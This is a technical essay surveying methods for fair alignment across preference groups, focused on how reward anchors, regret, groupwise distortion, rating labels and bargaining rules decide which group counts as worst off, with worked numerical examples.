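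At the upper limit of the table, regret is still not quite the same as gain over the reference. A stronger penalty shrinks the variance term and the gains any policy can produce at about the same rate, so the variance term still affects which group comes out lowest, even when the anchor is very close to the reference mean.

At the other end, the KL penalty provides some protection against unusual responses. If the reference policy produces a response with probability q, the anchor is at least that response's reward minus β log(1/q). For a response with reward 4 and probability 0.01, this lower bound is 3.54 when β = 0.1 but below zero when β = 1. The protection disappears as β falls, and the anchor then depends on the highest score the reward model gives to any string, where the score is least reliable.

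### Expensive tastes

Using a group's best as its zero favors a group whose best is very high, and the earlier three-response example shows how this can harm others. Group 1's rewards for A, B and C are 1, ½ and 0, and group 2's are 0, ½ and 1. Without a KL penalty, minimax regret picks B, or an equally good mixture, and leaves each group half a point short of its best. Adding the response D, which group 2 hates, changed the winner under all three conventions for shifting or rescaling rewards, but it doesn't affect regret because each group's best is still worth 1.

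Adding a response that group 2 loves can change the best shared policy, even if that policy never produces the response. Suppose the model can also produce E, worth 1.5 to group 2 and −2 to group 1. Group 2's regret under B rises from 0.5 to 1, and the best policy becomes an equal mixture of B and C. Group 1's value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and group 2's rises to 0.75. Group 1 loses value only because group 2 would have enjoyed E, which group 1 strongly dislikes.

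Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin objected that equality of welfare would give more resources to people who had cultivated expensive tastes, because they need more to be equally satisfied. Comparing groups by regret similarly gives a group priority if its ideal model is exceptionally good for it, even when that model would be bad for everyone else.

However, a group's best achievable reward can also be high because the group has a need. Blind users might get great value from a model that describes every image in detail, and a developer could reasonably count their shortfall in full. Comparisons can measure how strongly a group prefers a response but not whether the preference comes from a need or a cultivated taste, so anyone who wants to treat the two differently needs other information.

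One common reply is to measure each group's regret as a share of its range,

[M_u − V_u(π)] / (M_u − m_u),

where M_u and m_u are the group's highest and lowest possible values. If group 2's rewards for A, B and C were 0, 1 and 2, plain minimax regret would give group 2 two thirds of its best and group 1 only one third. Scaling by range gives each of them half. It also removes the need for a common unit.

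Scaling regret by each group's range makes the result depend on the worst response as well as the best. With E available, group 1's range is 3, from −2 to 1, and group 2's is 1.5. Response C leaves each group a third of its range short, so scaled regret picks C, and group 1's value falls to 0, which is lower than under plain regret. Group 1 loses out because its strong dislike of E widens its range, so its other losses are a smaller share of that range. Scaled regret also ignores how strong a group's preferences are, as does the convention of rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1. Developers can measure the range from a disagreement point instead of the worst response, as Kalai and Smorodinsky do, but they then have to defend that point as well as the best response.

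### Groupwise distortion

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also compare each group with its own best, but they use a ratio. They take the measure from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), in which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang applied it to the population as a whole. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of m responses to a prompt. Group k's distortion under a policy π is

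W_k* / W_k(π),

where W_k(π) is the members' average utility and W_k* is the highest average that any one fixed distribution over responses could give them. Both the policy and the fixed distribution must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference. A distortion of 1.25 means that the group gets 80% of its best.

Their policy takes a person's group memberships as input and can serve different responses to different people, unlike the shared policies discussed so far. If the groups didn't overlap, developers could train a separate policy for each and there would be no conflict between them. But a 50-year-old woman with children may belong to three groups, each with a different ideal, and she can receive only one distribution of responses. Treating every combination of K groups as a new group could require up to 2^K separate policies, each trained on very little data.

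The algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), keeps one distribution and one weight for each group. When a new person arrives, it mixes the distributions of that person's groups and collects a single comparison from the person. It then updates those groups' distributions and weights, giving more weight to a group whose own distribution would have done better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

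Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability for all groups at once, no permitted fixed distribution beats the learned policy by more than a small margin in a group's head-to-head choices. The margin is roughly proportional to √(m/(T p_k)), where T is the number of comparisons and p_k is the group's share of the population. This rate requires one response in each comparison to come from the current policy. The margin depends on the number of groups only through a logarithm, so protecting many overlapping groups requires little extra data, although small groups still need a large T.

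They then convert this margin into utility by assuming that each person chooses a over b with probability σ(s[U(a) − U(b)]), where U is the person's utility and s, the same for everyone, measures how reliably choices follow it. As the comparison error vanishes, the bound on every group's distortion approaches

(s/2) × (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1).

The bound is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.07 for s = 4, and it grows like s/2 for larger s. It gets worse as choices become more reliable because reliable choices show which of two responses is preferred but little about how strongly.

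No algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case if group membership gives no information about preferences. A construction that Brodkey and colleagues take from Gölz and colleagues shows why. Let s = 4, and suppose that 17% of a group value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 83% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Averaged over the group, each response in a comparison has a 50% chance of being preferred, so no algorithm can tell from the data which response is special. But the special response has an average utility of 0.17, about twice that of the others.

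The bound holds for any amount of disagreement within a group. Brodkey and colleagues prove a tighter bound for groups whose members mostly agree. If almost all members share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to choose it every time, the group's distortion approaches one.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used them as utilities. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with low to middling coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. They gave the algorithm one simulated comparison from each respondent in the training data and measured distortion using other respondents' ratings.

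In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as each one. The table gives the mean distortion of the worst-off group in each run. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains one policy for everyone that no alternative beats in comparisons averaged over the population. In the columns marked "exact", the higher-rated option always wins, with ties broken at random.

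| Method | Coffee, exact | Coffee, s = 4 | Sky answers, exact | Sky answers, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| GLHF with one group, everyone | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study with exact choices, the approximate 95% interval for the difference between GLHF and NLHF is 0.15 to 0.25. The second row of the table uses the same algorithm without the group information, so most of the improvement seems to come from serving groups differently. The two methods that serve everyone alike did worse on the worst-off group than no training. They moved towards coffees that the population liked but some subgroups didn't.

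These results don't test the theorem closely, because exact choices correspond to an infinite s, where the bound is infinite and so guarantees nothing. Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory, and they examined the coffee data before settling on the groups. The gain on coffee over the untrained policy is also modest. With noisier choices (s = ½ and s = 1), a version that drew its comparisons at random did slightly worse than no training.

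A ratio, unlike a difference, also requires a true zero. Suppose one group gets 0.5 out of a possible 0.6 and another gets 0.78 out of 0.9. Their distortions are 1.20 and 1.15, so the first group is worse off. Adding 1 to all of the first group's utilities lowers its distortion to 1.07, so the second group is now worse off. The regrets are 0.10 and 0.12 before and after the change. Bradley-Terry rewards have no true zero, so developers can't calculate distortion from them. Brodkey and colleagues set a zero by treating the lowest rating as zero utility for everyone. The ratio doesn't need a common unit, though, because doubling a group's utilities doubles both terms of the ratio.

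This approach also differs from methods that minimise the largest training loss of any group, because it compares each group's result with that group's own optimum. Those methods can leave a group far from the lowest loss it could achieve.

### Uncertainty about one reward and disagreement between groups

Much of the work on minimax regret concerns a different problem, in which a decision-maker has one objective but is unsure exactly what it is. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) traces this use to Boutilier and colleagues, who applied it to choosing for someone whose preferences are only partly known. It also notes that a regret bound for one set of available options doesn't generally transfer to another. Groups' regrets don't generally transfer either. If developers ban some responses or change the base model, every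 group's best policy may change, so they have to recalculate the anchors.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet apply the idea to errors in a reward model. They assume that the true rewards of the responses to a prompt differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total, and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. For a given policy, the worst case is that the whole error falls on one response with a high learned reward that the policy rarely produces. The policy they choose therefore gives some probability to responses whose learned rewards are close to the highest.

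They compare minimising the worst-case regret with maximising the worst-case value, a more common cautious rule. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 1. The worst-case value is highest when the policy splits its probability equally between the first two responses. The worst-case regret is lowest with a 60:40 split, which makes more use of the learned ranking. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the learned ranking is correct, the regret rule always does at least as well as the value rule on the true rewards.

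They fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate reward model not used in training. The worst-case-value method reached a peak improvement of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. The best version of the regret method reached 1.43, and a simpler version, with a fixed δ and all of the correction on one sampled response, reached 1.17. These results support regret over worst-case value as a form of caution, but the regret method's advantage over GRPO depended on refinements that the simpler version lacked.

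*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses worst-case value to guard against a different error, a change in the distribution of prompts. This makes the arbitrary constant matter again, even with a single reward. The worst distribution puts more weight on prompts with low rewards, and C(x) can make a prompt's rewards low without affecting any comparison. This wouldn't matter if a model could respond ideally to every prompt, but a real network shares its parameters between prompts. Training could therefore improve its responses to prompts that merely have low constants and worsen its responses to others. Using regret instead would remove C(x) from each prompt, so the constants wouldn't affect which prompts count as worst.

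None of these methods protects groups from one another. Wang, Liu and Blanchet allow users to have different rewards, but their objective depends only on the average reward. If two groups had exactly opposed rewards, the average would be the same for every response. If developers knew that average exactly, any policy would then have zero regret, even one that always gave one group its least favourite response.

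Both problems take the largest regret over a set of rewards, so their formulas can look identical. Under uncertainty, at most one reward in the set is correct, so the largest regret may never occur. When the rewards belong to different groups, each is correct for someone, and the group with the largest regret does bear that loss. More comparisons shrink a set of plausible rewards towards one, until minimax regret becomes ordinary fine-tuning. With groups, more comparisons make the estimate of each group's reward more precise but do not bring the groups' preferences closer together.

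## Asking people for levels, or doing without reward levels

A developer who finds every anchor built from comparisons unconvincing can instead ask people directly how good a response is, as Brodkey and colleagues did when they used coffee ratings to calculate groupwise distortion. Another option is to choose an objective that never compares the groups' reward levels.

### Labels for single responses

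Suppose annotators see one response at a time and label it good or bad. A reward model can learn from these labels if r_u(x, y) stands for the log-odds that a member of group u calls the response good:

p(good | x, y) = σ(r_u(x, y)), so r_u(x, y) = log[p / (1 − p)].

Training minimises −log σ(r) for each response labelled good and −log σ(−r) for each one labelled bad. Wang and colleagues point out that this loss is a proper scoring rule, so its average is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. With enough labels, the reward therefore approaches the true log-odds, and adding a constant to it would worsen the fit. A reward of 2 corresponds to a prediction that 88% of the group will call a response good. Adding 1 raises the prediction to 95%, which can be checked against the labels. At a reward of zero, both labels are equally likely.

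Developers can also keep their comparisons. Labelling a response good has the same mathematical form as preferring it to an imaginary response with a reward of zero, so one reward model can train on both kinds of data. The labels fix the reward level, and the comparisons add information about differences in reward between responses. If people are less consistent in one task than in the other, the model also needs a scale factor between the two.

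Ratings, for example from 1 to 5, give finer information about levels, although people use rating scales differently. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on comparisons, then combines the two. The combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the best result at the time. But RewardBench tests whether a model gives the better of two responses the higher score, so adding C(x) to the rewards would not change the result. The score is evidence that ratings help to rank responses, but it does not show that rating levels are comparable between people.

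### Letting annotators reject every response

Annotators can also provide level information by turning down everything they are shown. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), labellers choose one of several responses or an outside option, which means that none is good enough. The model follows a standard assumption from economics about the random part of people's choices, and sets the reward of the outside option to zero. With two responses, the probability that a labeller rejects both is then

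1 / (1 + e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, labellers reject both 21% of the time. Adding 2 to each reward doesn't change how often they pick the first response over the second, but it lowers the rejection rate to 3.5%. The rejection rate therefore determines the constant added to the rewards.

The method assumes that a labeller's threshold varies with the prompt. Someone may accept a rough answer to a casual question but not to a medical one. Zero reward then marks a different response quality on each prompt, so a group's average reward measures how far the responses exceed its own standards.

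An annotator may decline to choose for reasons other than rejecting both responses. *DPO Unchained* (2025) interprets abstention as a sign that the person can't compare the two options. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict, where a person has strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, where no strong reason favours either option. If developers treated all of these cases as rejections, a group that found the responses hard to compare would seem worse off than it is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave annotators a less ambiguous option, "Neither response is valid", and otherwise required them to choose.

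Rejections can also depend on the other options offered. In *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020), each real option has a fixed value, but the value of the outside option changes with the menu. The zero could then shift from one pair of responses to the next. Asking about one response at a time should reduce this problem. Naming a concrete alternative, such as receiving no answer, should also reduce it, and turns the outside option into a disagreement point.

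### Whether "acceptable" means the same to everyone

Labels remove the free constant from the reward, but using them to compare groups requires assuming that "acceptable" marks the same level of welfare in every group. To see what happens when it doesn't, suppose we could measure welfare on a common scale, and the log-odds of an "acceptable" label equaled a group's welfare minus its standard. Policies P and Q each give one fixed response.

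| | Welfare under P | Welfare under Q | Standard | Acceptable under P | Acceptable under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 27% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 73% |

Max-min on welfare picks P, where the lowest welfare is 2. Max-min on the labels picks Q, because group 1 has the lower acceptance rate under both policies and does better under Q. Using the labels therefore moves one point of welfare from the worse-off group to the better-off group.

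More labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the acceptance rates would be the same if both groups had a standard of 0 and group 1's welfare were −1 under P and 0 under Q. In that case, group 1 really would be worst off. The reward now contains the group's standard instead of a constant left over from training, and comparisons and labels together can't separate that standard from the group's welfare.

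People who have always been badly served may learn to expect little, a pattern philosophers call adaptive preferences. A max-min objective based on labels would then give them low priority.

A developer can avoid the assumption by dropping the claim about welfare. The "worst off" group would then be the one furthest below, or least above, its own standard, and the developer would aim to give every group responses that it accepts. The developer can use surveys to check whether the model does this, but would still have to explain why a group with demanding standards should have priority, which is close to the problem of expensive tastes.

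### Measuring strength of preference

Some researchers have recently argued that alignment needs more than binary comparisons, but the extra information they collect is not always about reward levels. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model if it sees only which response won each comparison. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100 points, while another improves the responses to two other prompts by 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall.

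Whitfill and Slocum also object to inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are almost the same, but the medical improvement matters much more.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. The payments were hypothetical, and labellers reported that each question took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. To put the answers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's answers by their standard deviation. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than a DPO model trained on the choices alone. Part of this advantage may come from the units, since DPO's implied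 rewards are in log-odds, but the result still suggests that the amounts contain information that the choices lack.

If w is the amount a labeller would pay to move from response y to response y', the training loss is

[r(x, y') − r(x, y) − w]².

Adding C(x) to both rewards leaves this unchanged, so the level is still arbitrary. This is harmless in their setting, because they maximise an average and model a single preference, the developer's, but it would not solve the original problem in max-min training. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives every labeller the same spread, and so hides any difference in how much they care overall. Developers could get a zero from the same kind of question by asking what people would pay to receive a response instead of no answer, but the amounts would also depend on how much money people have.

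Caradonna and Raines give a general reason why a common unit doesn't supply a common level. Their unit is a transfer that raises everyone's utility equally. If φ_t(x) is the situation x with t units of the transfer added, then every person's utility must satisfy

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t.

Money gives people a common unit of utility if an extra dollar always adds the same amount to everyone's utility. If this holds for Ana and Ben, adding 10 to all of Ben's utilities doesn't change how much a dollar adds, so they still share a unit, but the person with the lower utility may now be Ana. Caradonna and Raines prove that a set of increasing transformations always preserves a common unit only if it multiplies everyone's utility by the same positive number and adds a constant, which can differ between people.

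They then consider a planner who uses only what the common unit measures and meets conditions close to those in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem. This planner must rank options by the sum of utilities, and the constants don't affect that ranking. Solving the unit problem therefore strengthens the case for the sum but doesn't help justify max-min.

Some groups don't have a common unit in this sense. The transfer has to benefit everyone, but in the earlier three-response example the two groups' interests are exactly opposed, so no change in the policy benefits both.

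Comparisons may also fail to reveal whether people want the model to protect the worst-off group. Flanigan and Si show that egalitarian views about a decision rule are inseparable, meaning that the choice someone favours in one case can depend on what the rule does in others. For example, they might want a response that favours group 1 if the model favours group 2 elsewhere, and a response that favours group 2 otherwise. A comparison on a single prompt cannot capture this condition. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people about such priorities directly.

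### Minimising the largest group loss

The other way to proceed is to compare groups by a quantity that comparisons do determine. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the training loss. (The method shares the acronym GRPO with group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm.) They add the group's name or description to the prompt, giving x_g, and train the language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does. If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the objective is

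min over π of max over g of E[−log σ(β h_π(x_g, y_w, y_l))],

where h_π = log[π(y_w | x_g)/π_ref(y_w | x_g)] − log[π(y_l | x_g)/π_ref(y_l | x_g)].

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it draws a comparison, increases the weight of that comparison's group by a factor that grows with the loss, and rescales the weights to add up to one. It then updates the model with a gradient multiplied by that group's weight. A correction for group size keeps the algorithm from neglecting groups with little data.

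The constant C_u(x) has no effect on this loss, because people's choices don't depend on it and h_π is a difference between two responses. "Worst off" now means the group whose recorded choices the model predicts least well.

A group can be hard to predict without being badly served. Suppose one group picks its favourite of two responses 95% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. If the model predicts both rates exactly, its expected loss is 0.20 for the first group and 0.61 for the second. If it instead predicts 75% for the first group, that group's loss rises to 0.34, still well below 0.61. The algorithm then keeps shifting weight to the second group, whose loss can't fall any further, even though only the first group's predictions can be improved.

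Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would solve this. The first group's excess loss would then be 0.14 and the second's would be zero. But the lowest possible loss is itself a kind of anchor, and developers would have to estimate it, perhaps by training a separate model for each group.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method with the language model Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. Pairing answers this way removes the noise in the example above. Over five runs, a version with a squared loss had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the same method without group weights. But an answer that only 40% of a country's respondents picked could still win every comparison, so the results don't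 show how the method treats groups whose members disagree.

Including the group in the prompt also greatly reduces the conflict between groups, because the model can give each group its own best responses. Ramesh and colleagues show that maximising the worst-off group's KL-penalised reward then leads to the same ideal policy as ordinary training. Groups then compete only because they share the network's parameters and the training data. The method gives less guidance when the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to and everyone has to share one policy.

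### Prediction accuracy as utility

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's utility by how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences. It covers the case where developers can afford human labels for only some comparisons and use an AI model's predictions for the rest. A person's "supervision utility" is 1 minus the mean squared error (Brier loss) of the labels, where human labels count as having no error.

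Ding and colleagues' algorithm assigns each human label where it estimates the largest gain in a welfare function. A parameter ρ sets how much priority people with low utility get. They prove that if only one allocation of labels maximises the lowest utility, that allocation also maximises the welfare function once ρ is negative enough. Max-min is thus a limiting case, and the worst-off person is the one whose preferences the labels represent least accurately.

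This utility has the same zero and unit for everyone, because prediction errors are all measured on the same scale. But it measures the quality of the training data, not what a person gets from the finished model. A developer could know exactly what someone wants and still train a model that gives them something else.

Noise causes the same difficulty as before. Someone who picks their favourite 70% of the time gets a utility of 0.79 if the AI model predicts exactly 70%. Someone who picks their favourite 95% of the time gets a utility of 0.91 even if the AI model wrongly predicts 75%. With equal priorities, the next human label would go to the first person, although the AI model already describes that person's preferences correctly.

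In tests with Qwen3-4B, Ding and colleagues gave priority to people with low utility and to a designated target group. Obtaining the dataset's true labels for 20% of the comparisons recovered 75–86% of the gap in average predictive utility between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. The dataset used synthetic preferences for invented personas, so these stand-ins for human labels did not come from the people they were meant to represent.

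### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces a policy's value with its rank among all possible policies. The paper studies decision problems with many steps, but the idea is easiest to see with one prompt. If the prompt has three possible responses, each policy is a list of three probabilities, and all such lists form a triangle. A policy's rank for group u is the share of the triangle's area occupied by policies that the group likes no better. With more than three responses, the rank is a share of volume instead of area.

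A policy's rank for a group is the chance that a policy drawn uniformly at random would be no better for that group. Shifting the group's rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change its order of preference, so it doesn't change the ranks. A developer can then maximise the lowest rank, and the worst-off group is the one that prefers the largest share of possible policies to the one chosen.

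In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues found quantile fairness, which guarantees everyone at least a certain rank, especially appealing. They also adapt the proportional veto core, in which any x% of the people can veto x% of the policies. With n people, this gives each person a rank of roughly 1/n or higher. Other rules in the paper give no special priority to the worst off. The Borda count, for example, adds up everyone's ranks.

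Ranks depend on how we count the possible policies. Suppose A and B are the only two responses, group 1 prefers A, and group 2 prefers B. The policy that maximises the lowest rank produces each response half the time. Now suppose B comes in two wordings that both groups find equally good. A random policy then produces B two thirds of the time on average, so group 2 needs more than an even chance of B to reach the same rank as before. The policy that maximises the lowest rank now produces A only 29% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed.

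Language models make this worse because they can produce an enormous number of strings, most of them gibberish. A random policy would spread its probability over so many of these that nearly all random policies would have about the same value for a group. Any sensible policy would then have a rank close to 1 for every group, and the ranks would not show which group was worst off. Developers could instead rank responses against samples from the reference policy, but those ranks would again be win rates against a reference.

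### The von Neumann winner

Zhong, Gao and colleagues, in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, the 2026 revision discussed earlier, also consider preferences that no reward function can represent. A group might usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For each group u, they define the margin of response y over response y' as

N_u(y, y') = 2 P_u(y preferred to y') − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1. They average these margins over the groups to get N(y, y'), then look for the policy p that solves

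max over p of min over q of Σ p(y) q(y') N(y, y').

The solution, called a von Neumann winner, is a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any rival policy at least half the time when every group counts equally. The margins come directly from choice probabilities, so there is no additive constant to set.

The minimum in this formula is over rival policies, not groups, so the method has no notion of a worst-off group. Suppose two groups prefer A to B 90% of the time and a third prefers B to A 90% of the time. The average margin of A over B is 0.27, so the von Neumann winner always produces A, and the third group always gets the response it likes less. Zhong and colleagues show that, for two groups whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the method agrees with the sum of rewards.

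In the three-response example from the same paper, the two groups' margins cancel, so every average margin is zero. Every policy is then a von Neumann winner, including one that always produces A, group 2's least favourite response. Zhong and colleagues use this example to show that pooled comparisons can't identify B as the compromise, and averaging the groups' margins has the same weakness.

Developers could take the groups into account again by finding the rival that beats the policy by the largest margin in each group, then minimising the largest of these margins. "Worst off" would mean the group most likely to prefer some alternative. In the three-response example, always producing B loses to each group's favourite by 0.245, while producing A and C equally often loses by 0.231. This rule therefore chooses the lottery between A and C over the compromise B, even though both give each group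 an expected reward of ½. It does so because win rates flatten for large differences in reward, so one large loss counts for less than two losses of half the size.

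## Which group counts as worst off under each anchor

The following example shows how much the anchor can change both the policy and which group is worst off. For a single prompt, the model can give the current default response, R, or one of three alternatives, A, B or C. The rewards are invented, and the calculations ignore the KL penalty.

| | R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
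| Group 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Group 1 strongly prefers C. Group 2 prefers A, but its rewards cover a narrower range. Both groups like A better than R.

### Reducing two anchors to one number

With two groups, the anchors affect the result only through their difference, c = a_1 − a_2, because

min[V_1 − a_1, V_2 − a_2] = min[V_1 − c, V_2] − a_2,

and the final a_2 lowers every policy's score by the same amount. R can't win, because A is better for both groups. At c = −2, the minimum in square brackets on the right is 3 for both A and B, and a lower c favours A. At c = 2, it is 1 for both B and C, and a higher c favours C. Max-min therefore picks A when c is below −2, B when c is between −2 and 2, and C when c is above 2.

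| Anchor | Value for groups 1 and 2 | c | Max-min choice | Worse off under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response R | 0, 3 | −3 | A | Group 2 |
| Lowest reward | 0, 1 | −1 | B | Group 2 |
| Mean under a uniform reference policy | 2.75, 2.75 | 0 | B | Tie |
| Coin toss between the groups' favourites | 4, 2.5 | 1.5 | B | Group 1 |
| Best KL-penalised value, β = 1 | 5.635, 3.193 | 2.442 | C | Group 1 |
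| Highest reward | 7, 4 | 3 | C | Group 1 |

The fifth row uses the KL penalty only to calculate the anchor, log E_ref[exp(r_u)], with a uniform reference policy. This anchor is the zero point implicit in DPO rewards.

Response B gives both groups a raw reward of 3, so the last column depends only on the sign of c. Compared with R, group 1 gains 3 points from B and group 2 gains none, so group 2 is worse off. Compared with each group's favourite response, B is 4 points short for group 1 and 1 point short for group 2, so group 1 is worse off. Both descriptions of B are correct, but they are based on different definitions of disadvantage.

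### Mixing responses

A language model can also vary its response. Let it produce C with probability q and A otherwise, so that V_1 = 1 + 6q and V_2 = 4 − 3q. At q = 1/3, both groups get 3, exactly what they get from B, so leaving B out of the mixture loses nothing. Raising q helps group 1 and hurts group 2. The lowest anchored value is therefore highest where the two are equal:

1 + 6q − c = 4 − 3q, which gives q = (3 + c)/9.

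If this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best q is the nearer endpoint. The table also includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions with R as the disagreement point. Its last column shows the best q after doubling all of group 1's rewards and recalculating the anchors.

| Rule and anchor | Share of C (q) | Values for groups 1 and 2 | Share of C after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min, response R | 0 | 1, 4 | 0 |
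| Max-min, lowest reward | 2/9 | 2.33, 3.33 | 1/15 |
| Max-min, reference mean | 1/3 | 3, 3 | 19/60 |
| Max-min, coin toss | 1/2 | 4, 2.5 | 1/2 |
| Max-min, best KL-penalised value | 0.60 | 4.63, 2.19 | 0.76 |
| Max-min, highest reward | 2/3 | 5, 2 | 4/5 |
| Nash, response R | 1/12 | 1.5, 3.75 | 1/12 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, response R | 2/15 | 1.8, 3.6 | 2/15 |

Group 1 dislikes the default response, which has a reward of 1 for it, and has a very good best response, with a reward of 5. These are its lowest and highest values among the anchors. Almost any change therefore looks like a gain for group 1 when measured from the default, while almost any compromise looks like a loss when measured from its best response.

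One bargaining solution maximises (1 + 6q)(1 − 3q), which gives q = 1/12. The other gives each group the same share of its largest possible gain over R. That gain is 1 point for group 2 and 3 points for group 1, whose gain is limited because a share of C above 1/3 would leave group 2 worse off than under R. Setting (1 + 6q)/3 = 1 − 3q gives q = 2/15.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky result depends on how developers define the largest gain. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the rule to a loan decision that affects a bank, an applicant and a regulator, and measures each party's gain against its ideal payoff. If developers set group 1's ideal at its highest reward, 7, without requiring group 2 to stay above R, the solution becomes q = 2/9.

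*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules as ways for two agents to choose a joint policy. With R as the baseline, the Nash rule gives C a share of 1/12, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it 2/15, and the egalitarian rule gives it 0. The utilitarian sum, 5 + 3q, is highest when the model always produces C. Agreeing on the baseline therefore doesn't determine the policy if the parties disagree about the rule.

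If developers instead measure the Nash product from zero, the shared constant C_0 that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward changes the result. The best share of C is then (21 + 3C_0)/36, capped at 1. This share is 7/12 with no constant, and once C_0 reaches 5, the Nash rule always produces C, as the sum does. When both values are far from zero, the product depends much less on the difference between them.

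### Ties at the optimum and the order of training

At the best mixture, the two groups are tied under most of these anchors, so neither counts as worse off. With the highest reward as the anchor, each group is 2 points short of its best, and with the lowest reward, each is 2.33 points above its worst. The anchor determines which quantity the max-min rule equalises, and therefore how the groups divide the possible rewards.

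During training, the groups are usually not tied, and the anchor determines which one the algorithm helps next. A uniform starting policy gives both groups a value of 2.75, so an algorithm that helps the group with the lowest anchored value starts with group 2 if c is negative and group 1 if c is positive.

Lu and Jiang show that a small, KL-regularised step changes an objective's expected reward by approximately the step size times the covariance between that objective's reward and the score being maximised. Under the uniform policy, the two groups' rewards have a covariance of −2.56, so a first step that trains on either group's reward lowers the other group's expected reward. With a step size of 0.01, training on group 1's reward raises group 1's expected reward by about 0.072 and lowers group 2's by about 0.026. Training on group 2's reward raises group 2's by only about 0.012 and lowers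 group 1's by about 0.026.

Near the best mixture, the algorithm goes back and forth between the groups. A small increase in q raises group 1's reward twice as much as it lowers group 2's, so a step for group 1 moves the mixture about twice as far as a step for group 2. The algorithm therefore has to pick group 2 about twice as often to stay near the optimum. This 1:2 ratio is the same for every anchor in the table that leads to a mixture of A and C. The algorithm would pick group 1 in about a third of the steps under both the lowest-reward and highest-reward anchors, but group 1 gets a value of 2.33 under the first and 5 under the second. A developer therefore can't tell from these counts how well the final policy serves each group.

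The earlier result that any choice of anchors corresponds to a set of group weights also has a limit here. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, every mixture of A and C has the same weighted sum, 3, so the weights don't select a particular mixture, but the anchor does. A KL penalty would break these ties.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use regret to decide which group should have more influence on training. They contrast this min-max regret criterion with the max-min rewards of Chakraborty and colleagues. They sort annotators into preference types, train one DPO-style model for each type, and combine the models into a single policy. In the simpler version of their algorithm, the types start with equal weights. After each round of weighted training, the algorithm estimates each type's regret and sets that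 type's new weight in proportion to exp(η × regret), where η is a learning rate.

In this scheme, raising c by 1 multiplies the ratio of group 1's weight to group 2's by exp(η). With η = 1 and the uniform policy, the two groups have equal weight under raw rewards. Group 1's share is 27% if the anchor is the lowest reward and 95% if it is the highest.

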